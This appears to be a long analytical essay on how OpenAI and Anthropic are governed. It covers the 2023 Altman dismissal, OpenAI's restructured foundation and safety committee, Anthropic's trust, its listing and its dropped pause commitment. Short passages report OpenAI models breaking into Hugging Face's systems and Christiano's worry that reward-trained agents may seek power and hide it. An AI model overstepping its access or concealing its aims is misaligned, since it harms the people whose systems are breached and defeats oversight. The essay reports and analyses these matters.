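Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. Murati, whom the board had appointed two days earlier, planned to rehire Altman and was one of several executives pushing for a new board. The directors looked for somebody else to run the company. Two candidates reportedly said no, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, declined to discuss a deal that could have merged the two companies. The board settled on Emmett Shear, who had run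 the streaming site Twitch. Dozens of employees announced they were resigning.

On Monday Microsoft hired Altman and Brockman to start a new AI research team. The same day 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it and apologised for his part in the dismissal.

On Tuesday 21 November, the board agreed under pressure to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed on the board and was joined by the economist Lawrence Summers and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive who became chair. Altman and Brockman stayed off the board for the time being, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. Fortune (2023) reported his formal reinstatement on 29 November.

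### Why the decision did not hold

Hardly anyone argued that the board lacked the power to dismiss Altman, but nearly everything of value at OpenAI depended on people who could leave. A threat to resign is usually weak, because each employee has to find another job and can't be sure that colleagues will follow. Once Altman was at Microsoft, the staff could move there together. If they had gone, the nonprofit would have kept full legal control of a company with 25 employees, and the work would have continued at Microsoft, an ordinary corporation with no nonprofit above it. Judged by the mission alone, giving in may have been the better choice by Monday evening.

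The letter is good evidence of the staff's power but much weaker evidence of their opinion of Altman. Many of them owned shares and stood to make money from the sale. Toner said in 2024 that many had feared retaliation if they did not support him. After the first few hundred signatures, anyone who refused to sign also risked being left at a company that nearly everyone else had quit.

The directors also handled the dismissal badly. They had a dossier of about 70 pages, compiled by Sutskever and others, but the public and the staff got a single phrase from them. They told no major investor in time for it to matter. They chose an interim chief executive without making sure that she would defend the decision. Better preparation would have helped, though it had a price. Altman was himself a director, and any wider consultation would have risked giving him time to organise. As it was, he went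 home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile", spending more than twelve hours a day on calls, according to the New Yorker reporters Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. (thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes their April 2026 article at length.)

Staff had stopped OpenAI's leaders before. Farrow and Marantz describe an early idea, known inside the company as the "countries plan", to raise money by playing governments off against each other. Executives dropped it after several employees talked about quitting. Page Hedley, who worked there at the time, thought Altman had been more worried about losing staff than about the danger of a war between great powers. Brockman says he was never serious about the plan. If Hedley is right, employees had effective power over the chief executive years before they used it against the board, and the first time, they used it for caution.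 Whether such a check makes a company safer depends on what its employees want.

The choice of successors also suggests that a change of leader might not have made OpenAI much more cautious, even if the dismissal had held. Murati tried to bring Altman back. Shear wanted to investigate the dismissal, but he also expressed interest in commercialising OpenAI with the board's support. The dismissal lasted only five days, which was too short to test this.

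### The law firm's review

Taylor and Summers oversaw the investigation. They chose the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out, as OpenAI (2023) announced that December. The firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024.

The law firm WilmerHale concluded that the board's public statement had accurately described its decision and reasons. It found that the board had dismissed Altman because trust between him and the directors had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The board had moved on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer its concerns, and had not expected to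 destabilise the company.

OpenAI treated this as vindication. Its board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, gave Altman his seat back and elected three more directors. It also set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and tightened its conflict-of-interest policy. But little short of a crime would oblige a board to dismiss a chief executive, and the lawyers accepted that these directors were free to dismiss Altman. Taylor told reporters that the old board had "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop (2024). The findings are consistent both with Altman having misled the directors and with the directors having overreacted. Taylor and Summers were not ideally placed to settle which, because they had gained their seats through the deal that brought Altman back.

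The finding about product safety is easy to misread, because some of what Altman allegedly kept from the board concerned safety. Toner said in May 2024 that he had withheld information about the release of ChatGPT and about his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had given the board "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at the company. Farrow and Marantz also report that Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review, and that Altman briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. McCauley learned of it from an employee who pulled her aside after a meeting. Taylor responded to safety explanations in general by saying that the board's concerns had simply been about trust.

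Both accounts can be true. Even if directors have no complaint about any particular product, they cannot oversee safety if they don't believe what the chief executive tells them about it, because he is their main source. By Toner's account, the board acted because it could no longer rely on the information it needed to oversee the company.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, sued Altman, Brockman and the company, accusing them of turning a charity into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. He also sued Microsoft for helping them. By then he ran xAI, a competitor. Ruwitch (2026) reports that he wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion. He also wanted the court to dismantle the for-profit company and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts.

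In an October 2025 deposition in the case, Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He testified that most of the screenshots in it had come from Murati, and that the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced. If so, Murati, the directors' first choice as successor, had supplied much of their evidence, yet by Sunday she was working for Altman's return. The directors seem to have assumed that people who complained about Altman in private would stand by a decision to remove him.

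The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. She also dismissed the claim against Microsoft, which told Fortune (2026) that the facts and the timeline had "long been clear".

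OpenAI won outright on the statute of limitations, so the verdict is not evidence of whether Altman and Brockman were loyal to the charity or betrayed it. An Associated Press analysis published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), concluded that the trial had damaged both sides.

### The New Yorker investigation

Farrow and Marantz published their investigation of Altman in April 2026. It was based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s weekend*. The documents include Sutskever's dossier and notes that Amodei kept while he worked at OpenAI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the investigation's description of the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". The table lists the main allegations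 about how Altman and OpenAI treated directors and colleagues, with the replies.

| Allegation | Reply |
|---|---|
| When the board pressed him after the dismissal to admit a pattern of deception, Altman said he could not change his personality | Altman does not recall saying it |
| Altman secretly agreed with Brockman and Sutskever to resign as chief executive if both thought it necessary, which gave him a private board of his own choosing | Altman disputes this description and says he took the job only because others asked him to. Brockman calls the promise informal and "purely altruistic" |
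| Altman denied that a deal with Microsoft let it block OpenAI from merging with another developer, even after Amodei read the clause aloud to him | Altman does not remember this |
| Altman told Amodei and his sister Daniela that a senior executive had accused them of plotting a coup, then denied having said so | Altman recalls it differently, and says he accused them only of "political behavior" |
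| Holden Karnofsky, then a director, voted against OpenAI's capped-profit structure, and the company recorded an abstention | OpenAI says several employees remember him abstaining, and produced minutes that record it |
| WilmerHale wrote no report, and a person with direct knowledge denies that all the later directors received oral briefings | Altman believes that everyone who joined the board after his return received them |
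| Josh Kushner, an ally of Altman, phoned Murati after she had left OpenAI and seemed to threaten her reputation | Kushner's representative says the account lacks "full context". Altman says he did not know of the call |

Farrow and Marantz admit that neither set of documents contains conclusive evidence against Altman. Most of the incidents would be unremarkable on their own, and the case against him depends on their number. Amodei and Sutskever now run competing companies, which gives them a reason to want the story told, but they wrote their notes while still at OpenAI. Many of the other accusers are anonymous. Altman's memory lapses don't contradict the accounts, although nobody can be expected to remember every conversation from 2019. Notes from the time support Karnofsky's account of his vote, while the official minutes support OpenAI's.

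Altman replied to the article on his blog, hours after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. He called it "incendiary" and suggested that he had underestimated the power of words. He wrote that he was not proud of "being conflict averse" or of "handling myself badly in a conflict with our previous board". The Decoder reported that he was proud of resisting Musk's push for one-sided control of OpenAI. Altman's account of the break with Musk is more accurate than Musk's, according to thezvi, who considers Altman habitually dishonest.

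The allegation about the briefings matters most for the present structure. If some current directors never heard the detailed findings, the board that expressed full confidence in Altman knew less about him than the board that dismissed him. Some directors told Farrow and Marantz that doubts about the review could lead to another one.

### The structure since October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would have run the business, leaving the nonprofit to do charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, both pressed for a different arrangement. OpenAI completed a restructuring on 28 October 2025 that gives the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, control of the new corporation, OpenAI Group PBC.

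The foundation received 26% of the company's shares, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. At the end of 2025, its shares and share rights were together worth about $167 billion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026).

The foundation's control comes from a separate class of stock, Class N. Under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and can also remove them, as long as it holds that stock. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that the foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the board. Bracy, a critic of the restructuring, wants the US securities regulator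 to look into this. Selling the stake could benefit safety, because the foundation would then lose no money if a delayed release lowered the share price.

Other shareholders also have some power over the board. By a two-thirds vote, they can remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months. As long as the foundation holds 26% of the votes and opposes a removal, holders of about nine-tenths of the remaining votes would have to support it (66.7 / 74 = 0.90). The foundation would then choose the replacements. This is fairly strong protection against investors.

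The conditions on safety go further than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation. When OpenAI's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists this among the commitments that the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained in return for not objecting to the recapitalization. Delaware law makes Jennings the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, here all of humanity, so she can go to court if the foundation's directors neglect their duty, although members of the public can't.

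The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, does not sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings and receives everything its directors receive. The committee can demand further safeguards or halt a release, even for a model that passes every threshold in OpenAI's rules. California also required a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over what the company does on safety and security. The chief executive therefore decides whether to release a model, subject to the committee's power to stop it. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, says the committee has the final say on models such as Astra.

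California's attorney general must receive 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, or a reduction in the rights attached to the Class N stock. Senior executives must also be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

### How much the foundation controls in practice

*Not For Private Gain*, a campaign by former OpenAI staff and legal advocates, had opposed the restructuring. One of its leaders is Page Hedley, the former employee who described the end of the "countries plan". The campaign's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result a substantial improvement on the original proposal and the power over releases the most important change. The campaign's concerns were mostly about how the arrangement would work from day to day.

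At the time of the restructuring, every director of the foundation except Kolter was also a director of the company. These directors have to protect the mission when acting for the foundation but balance it against shareholders' interests when acting for the company, except on safety and security. California requires annual training in keeping the two duties apart, which probably won't change much. The campaigners noted that if these directors end up loyal mainly to the company, the foundation's power to appoint and dismiss them is meaningless.

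They also pointed out that OpenAI has not published the September 2024 board resolution containing the committee's detailed mandate, and that a few part-time directors can't supervise thousands of employees without their own full-time staff and outside experts. The warrant also gives the foundation a reason to prefer speed, because it rewards the foundation for a tenfold rise in value.

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The obvious counterexample is the board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023, though it was reversed in less than a week.

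A committee with a veto can influence a company without using it, since a company that expects a refusal may fix the problem first. From the outside, that looks the same as a committee that approves everything. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Kolter made no public comment on the recent safety incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of them. OpenAI shelved a version of Astra that September, but the public record doesn't establish whether the committee would have prevailed if Altman had wanted to release it.

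### Paul Christiano joins the foundation's board

Delaware had given the foundation a year to have at least two directors who did not also sit on the company's board. Paul Christiano became the second such director on 9 September 2026, less than two months before the deadline. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano had helped invent the standard method of training language models on human feedback while working at OpenAI. He left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which studied how to tell whether a model could endanger people.

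In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He described these numbers as a rough statement of belief with no precise model behind them. He did not think the AI industry, "including OpenAI, is currently on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level".

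Christiano thinks AI systems may soon do all AI research themselves, and that each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers. Within six months of that point, he thinks, the field could make more algorithmic progress than in nearly a decade before it. Developers also train their AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He considers recent incidents evidence that this worry is more than theoretical. He expects people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without more robust alignment.

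He thinks that only national and international coordination can make the risk acceptable, but that a single developer can still do a lot, including slowing down when necessary. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He said he did not mean his joining as an endorsement or criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and he asked outsiders to judge every developer by behaviour and results they can verify.

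The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), in which critics grade the company's first year under the agreements, describes the appointment as looking like a public relations move during an uproar over safety. It credits OpenAI with meeting the minimum requirement, since two of the foundation's eleven directors now have no seat on the company's board. California's memorandum, however, had called for one "current" director, besides Kolter, to serve only on the foundation's board. Read literally, that meant taking an existing director off the company's board, which would have reduced the overlap between the boards more than adding a newcomer did.

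The appointment still improves the committee in a way few others could have. A committee without a director who understands the technical evidence depends on management to interpret test results. Christiano can ask for the right logs and recognise a weak argument. He can also resign publicly, and after that statement OpenAI would find his resignation hard to explain away. Safety staff evidently consider the committee worth addressing, too. After OpenAI dismissed three of them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in October 2026, they wrote to the committee about their dismissal in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

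### If it happened again

If the foundation's directors lost confidence in the chief executive, removing him would formally take more steps than it did in 2023. The foundation controls the company's board, which employs the chief executive, so the directors would have to act as members of both boards or replace the company directors who refused. Kolter and Christiano hold two of the eleven votes on the foundation's board. If a simple majority is enough, they would need four more, all from people who also sit on the company's board.

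OpenAI's current directors are less likely than the 2023 board to try to dismiss the chief executive. In 2023 none of the outside directors held shares in OpenAI, and none had been chosen to prepare a stock market listing. In July 2026 the chief executives of Nubank and BNY joined OpenAI's boards ahead of a possible listing in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, wrote that the new directors were pressing the company harder for returns and saw "little chance of another dramatic termination". A board like this would need much stronger reasons to dismiss a chief executive, but it would probably do so much more competently than the old one did, with a successor ready and the main investors briefed.

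Most of the pressures that reversed the first dismissal remain. Staff can still leave, and rival developers would compete to hire them. Far more money is at stake, since OpenAI's valuation had reached $852 billion by the time of the Musk trial. The agreements with the attorneys general protect the foundation's rights over the company, but in 2023 investors and staff forced the nonprofit's directors to resign without attacking its rights. California's list of events that require 21 days' notice doesn't cover forced resignations. Delaware's broader requirement for notice of "significant changes in corporate governance" might, and a call from an attorney general that weekend could have slowed events. But neither state could have stopped staff from leaving, as 745 of them threatened to do.

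The new structure should work better in a dispute over a single model. Blocking a release doesn't require dismissing anyone or finding a successor. The committee can justify its decision with a test result, whereas the old board had to defend a judgement about Altman's honesty. The law requires committee members to ignore the share price, and they have a contract that the foundation could ask a court to enforce. Employees who would follow a dismissed founder to Microsoft are much less likely to leave over a six-week delay, and some would support it. The directors of 2023 had no contract giving them a comparable option short of dismissal.

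That protection weakens as the delay gets longer. A six-month block, while competitors release similar models, would cost investors and staff a lot of money, and a chief executive who opposed it could take the argument to them, as Altman did in 2023. The committee would then need the other directors to support it, or at least to refuse to replace its members, and nine of the eleven directors also answer for the company's results.

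## Anthropic: the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the dropped pause commitment

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They set up a company with ordinary investors, rather than one controlled by a nonprofit as OpenAI was, and later gave a small outside group, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to choose most of its directors. Anthropic also publicly promised to stop training if its safeguards fell behind its models. By the end of 2026, the trust shared control with a founders' voting bloc, and the company had withdrawn the promise.

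### What the trustees can do

The trust has five seats. Anthropic wanted trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and designed the trust so that they would have no financial interest in the company. They hold no shares and serve one-year terms. The remaining trustees fill any vacancy, and Anthropic says they consult the company when they do. The founders also helped pick the first trustees, as Stokel-Walker notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told him that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

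The trust had four trustees in October 2026, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is an astrophysicist at Harvard. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Trustees who might later want to work for the company have an incentive to stay on good terms with its executives, though nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced Cuéllar as a trustee. A waiting period of a year or two would remove that incentive with few drawbacks.

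None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees in 2023, is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. After reading the registration statement that Anthropic published before selling shares to the public, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". His complaint is reasonable, because the trust now lacks the kind of expertise that Christiano brought to OpenAI's safety committee. But Bernanke has probably had more practice than any AI researcher at making unpopular decisions in a crisis.

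The trust holds a single share of a special class, Class T, which has no economic value but lets the trustees elect and remove four of the seven directors. That number started lower and rose in stages, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained when the arrangement was new.

Anthropic must also notify the trustees before certain steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to somebody else or of most of the company's shares. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) assumes this notice is meant to let the trustees act through their directors before it is too late.

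The trustees can act only through directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. But Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that Anthropic's registration statement gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They can give advice and replace directors who ignore it.

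It is also unclear who at Anthropic makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for the board to decide. The board does have a safety and risk committee of two directors, both appointed by the trust. OpenAI's equivalent committee has a written power to halt a release, backed by a contract with California. Outsiders therefore have more say over who sits on the board at Anthropic than at OpenAI, but less say over individual models.

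### A majority that lasted a few weeks

The trust has appointed four directors: Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. Hastings co-founded Netflix, Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, and Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis. When Narasimhan joined on 14 April 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now held a majority of the board. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, answered "Kinda" when he checked whether Anthropic would keep its promise to reach that majority by September 2027.

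Kreps resigned in May, leaving three directors appointed by the trust and three others. The trust had not replaced him by late October. The charter that loops examined that month lets the chief executive break a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is a director. So for at least five months, the trust's three appointees could not have outvoted him and his allies, even by voting together.

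The trustees could have ended this at any time by filling the seat. They probably saw no contested vote coming, and good candidates take time to find. But a check that exists mainly for emergencies should be ready before one starts, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during these months.

### How shareholders could change the arrangement

Before the share sale, a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust, according to a paper on Harvard's legal scholarship described by Fortune (2026). The paper called this power a kill switch and also judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's. Until November 2025, one of the two routes for amending the trust required 75% of the voting power, excluding certain kinds of shares, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

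loops found no provision in the company's charter that would let shareholders override the trust. The charter does allow the Class T share to become an ordinary one, but only if the trust consents and several classes of shareholders agree by large majorities. Any kill switch must therefore be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published at that point. Readers could not tell how many investors it would take, or whether the trustees had signed away some of their freedom to choose directors in a separate voting agreement. For a company whose stated purpose concerns all of humanity, that was a strange thing to keep private.

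### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The listing left the trust's four seats in place but changed who elects the other seats and added a check on the trust.

| Seats | Who chose the directors before the listing | Who chooses them now |
|---|---|---|
| Four | The trust | The trust, though employees may have to vote on one of the four |
| Two | Holders of common shares | The founders |
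| One | Holders of preferred shares, meaning earlier investors | The founders |

The founders' control comes from another special share, Class F. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic gives this share 50.1% of the votes on every matter put to a general shareholder vote, including the three board seats outside the trust's control. A company owned by the seven founders holds it. If a majority of the remaining founders can't agree how to vote, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders.

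This shifts some power over the trust from investors to the founders, because it makes the old provision for terminating the trust harder for investors to use. However many shares they buy, investors have at most 49.9% of the general vote, so they could not reach any threshold above half without the founders. If termination still required 75% of that vote, the founders would also need about half of everyone else's votes, since (75 − 50.1) / 49.9 = 0.499.

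The new check applies to one of the trust's four directors, called the "designated" director. When the trustees appoint this director, or remove them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on a TechCrunch article. Employees other than the founders hold a class of shares for limited votes of this kind. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on the nominating committee but exempts companies with a controlling shareholder. Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI*, a Reuters report. She is Anthropic's president and board chair, and the chief executive's sister. Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters.

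The trustees therefore fully control three seats, and the founders control another three. The trust chooses the seventh director, but its choice needs the agreement of either the nominating committee or the employees. Mowshowitz concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That is right for the deciding seat, so the claim that "the trust elects a majority of the board" is true only if the committee or the employees agree to the trust's choice.

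There is a decent argument for the condition. In 2023, OpenAI's staff reversed their board's decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic has in effect written that power into its rules, but only for one seat, so a ballot could settle a dispute before staff left in large numbers. Trustees who won the ballot would also be much harder to defy than OpenAI's directors were. However, most of the voters would have savings that depend on the share price.

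Once most of the founders have left and their special share is gone, the trust becomes the strongest body in the company. The board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. That may be a good design for 2040, but many people at Anthropic expect the most dangerous decisions much sooner, while the founders are still in charge.

Anthropic's finances also matter, whatever the voting rules. It expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a concurrent private sale, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Mowshowitz put its cash before the listing at $131 billion, so it no longer has to please investors every year to survive. But it had also committed to $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*), and those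 payments would continue during a pause.

Some of the companies that supply Anthropic's computers are now also shareholders. Broadcom, which provides equipment and offers Anthropic loans to pay for it, bought about $1 billion of shares. Google bought about $10 billion, and the other financing that Anthropic could still request from it fell from $20 billion to $10 billion. Anthropic gives most of its business partners shares without votes, so they can't elect a director, but a supplier that is also a lender may be able to get Anthropic's attention without one.

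### The original promise and version 3.0

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the first safety framework from a frontier developer. It sorted models into levels loosely based on the safety levels of biology laboratories. Models with more dangerous capabilities needed stronger safeguards, and if its models advanced faster than its safeguards, Anthropic had to pause until the safeguards were ready.

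Anthropic released version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, saying that it kept what had worked and made the company's decisions more transparent (Anthropic, 2026). The table compares the parts about stopping.

| Subject | Original policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic would stop | A model reaches a dangerous capability before the matching safeguards are ready | Anthropic's leaders think both that it is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant |
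| What it would do | Pause or delay training of more capable models | Delay development |
| If competitors continue | The duty stands, but Anthropic may revise the policy if others make no similar commitments | No duty to delay unless Anthropic is in the lead |
| Safeguards | Requirements set in advance for each level | A published roadmap of goals that do not bind the company, and a promise to match competitors' measures if they work better and cost about the same |
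| What outsiders see | Whether a model has reached a level, and what safeguards that level requires | Risk Reports, in which Anthropic sets out its case that the risks are acceptable |

The first row matters most. Under the original policy, a test result could in principle force a stop that no executive wanted. Under version 3.0, a stop depends on executives judging that the company leads the field and that the risk is catastrophic. Both judgements are debatable, because the leader varies by benchmark and a company's managers will rarely be the first to call their own product a catastrophic risk. Controlplane Labs, an anonymous blog, calls the conditions "escape hatches".

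The old trigger was less automatic than it sounds, because Anthropic's own staff ran the tests and decided what counted as passing. Holden Karnofsky, the former OpenAI director now at Anthropic, took significant responsibility for the change. He described enormous pressure under the old policy to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He did not claim that Anthropic had made bad decisions as a result. But when a rule has a severe consequence, people are tempted to decide that it hasn't been triggered. If they give in, the company loses both the pause and an honest account of the risk.

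### Kaplan's reason and the objections

Jared Kaplan, a founder and the chief science officer, explained the decision to Time magazine, saying that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in the policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research. In a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, Anthropic blamed heightened competition and the lack of effective regulation.

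This is a respectable strategic argument, and many people who worry about AI accept it. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it had plenty of competitors and faced little regulation. At that time the company hoped other developers would adopt similar policies and governments would turn them into law. Many developers did publish policies, but laws such as California's let companies write their own rules. The value of Anthropic's pause commitment depended partly on other developers being bound as well, and the company dropped the commitment when they were not.

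The claim that a pause "would not help anyone" is too strong. A pause by a leading developer would give its safety researchers time with a model before the next one arrived, and it would show governments that a company with a lot to lose thinks the danger is real. Competitors would catch up, and the harm from that might outweigh these benefits, depending on how far ahead the company is and how long it stops. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, although no rule required it to.

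Critics of the change object that rewriting the rules after the fact defeats the purpose of a safety framework. A developer writes one in advance because it expects to judge badly later, when it has a finished model and customers waiting for it. If it changes a rule once the rule becomes hard to follow, the framework only describes what it would have done anyway. Controlplane Labs makes this point by comparing Kaplan's position with that of every company that never made a commitment. Some outsiders also recall Anthropic employees telling them to treat this policy, unlike vaguer statements about not speeding up AI, as a promise they could hold the company to.

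The text of the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise it. Careful readers knew this, but most people who had only heard the policy described did not, and Anthropic benefited from their misunderstanding for more than two years, including in hiring.

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, which researches AI governance, says its first reaction was rather negative, mainly because dropping the pause commitment makes it more likely that Anthropic will deploy models with unacceptable risks. It became more positive on a closer reading because the roadmap and the Risk Reports should make the company more transparent, although they still depend largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. GovAI also worried that other developers would use Anthropic's change as an excuse.

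In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz considers the hard commitments gone but gives the company some credit for breaking its promise openly, which he thinks is better than breaking it quietly later or editing it just before a release. That ranking seems right, but openness doesn't restore the promise, and anyone deciding how much weight to give Anthropic's next commitment should take this broken one into account.

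### What the board and the trust did about it

The earlier policy allowed changes only with the board's approval, after consultation with the trust. No trustee or director is known to have objected to version 3.0. It is also unclear what the trustees advised, or whether anyone suggested a compromise, such as keeping the duty to pause only for the most extreme capabilities.

Even if united, the trust's appointees could not have blocked the change by themselves. They made up at most half of the board in February, because they became a majority only when Narasimhan joined seven weeks later. They could have resigned or objected in public, and a resignation over the company's best-known safety promise would have drawn wide press coverage. Their silence most likely means that they agreed with Kaplan or thought the decision was management's to make. They may also have privately won changes that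 outsiders don't know about.

The episode complicates both the view that leaders determine what labs do and the view that incentives do. The stated reason for the change was competition, which supports the incentives view. But no investor is known to have demanded the change, and nobody was threatening to dismiss Amodei. The leaders chose to respond to competition this way, and a chief executive who thought it worthwhile to pause alone could presumably have kept the promise for at least another year.

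### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic behaved differently towards the US military. It asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, Anthropic did not give way, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger national security.

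Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to TNW's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

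Judged by what leaders do against their own interests, this is some of the best evidence available about any developer's leaders. They refused a powerful customer when no law required them to, and they kept refusing after they were punished. The refusal also had some benefits, since it probably pleased many employees and private customers, and the leaders may not have foreseen how far the government would go. But they knew by October, and they were still in court weeks before selling shares to the public. Investors could see the trouble too, since the headline of the article by Hoffman and colleagues included the phrase "Trump risk".

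The refusal is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's reasoning about pauses. If Anthropic won't supply the Pentagon on the Pentagon's terms, a less scrupulous competitor can, so by the logic of version 3.0, holding out alone should have helped nobody. One possible explanation is that the leaders will accept large losses to keep a commitment as long as the company stays at the frontier. Losing even a very large customer left Anthropic there with most of its business intact, whereas a long halt in training might not have. Another possible explanation is that people find it easier to refuse to do a specific wrong than to give up a benefit because of a danger that may never arise.

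Either way, the Pentagon case is weak evidence about how Anthropic would handle a model that might escape its control. A use restriction is written into a contract, so everybody can see when a customer asks to go beyond it, and the company only has to refuse. Deciding to stop training is harder because the decision rests on ambiguous tests and has to withstand opposition from the company's own researchers.

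The appeals ruling also makes it harder to argue that law can substitute for careful leaders. Being able to change, restrict or withdraw a model is a normal part of keeping it safe, but here a government treated a developer's influence over its models as grounds for a penalty. Any other developer with military contracts that wants to avoid a similar penalty now has a reason to promise customers that it won't interfere.

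### Whether anything has tested Anthropic's governance

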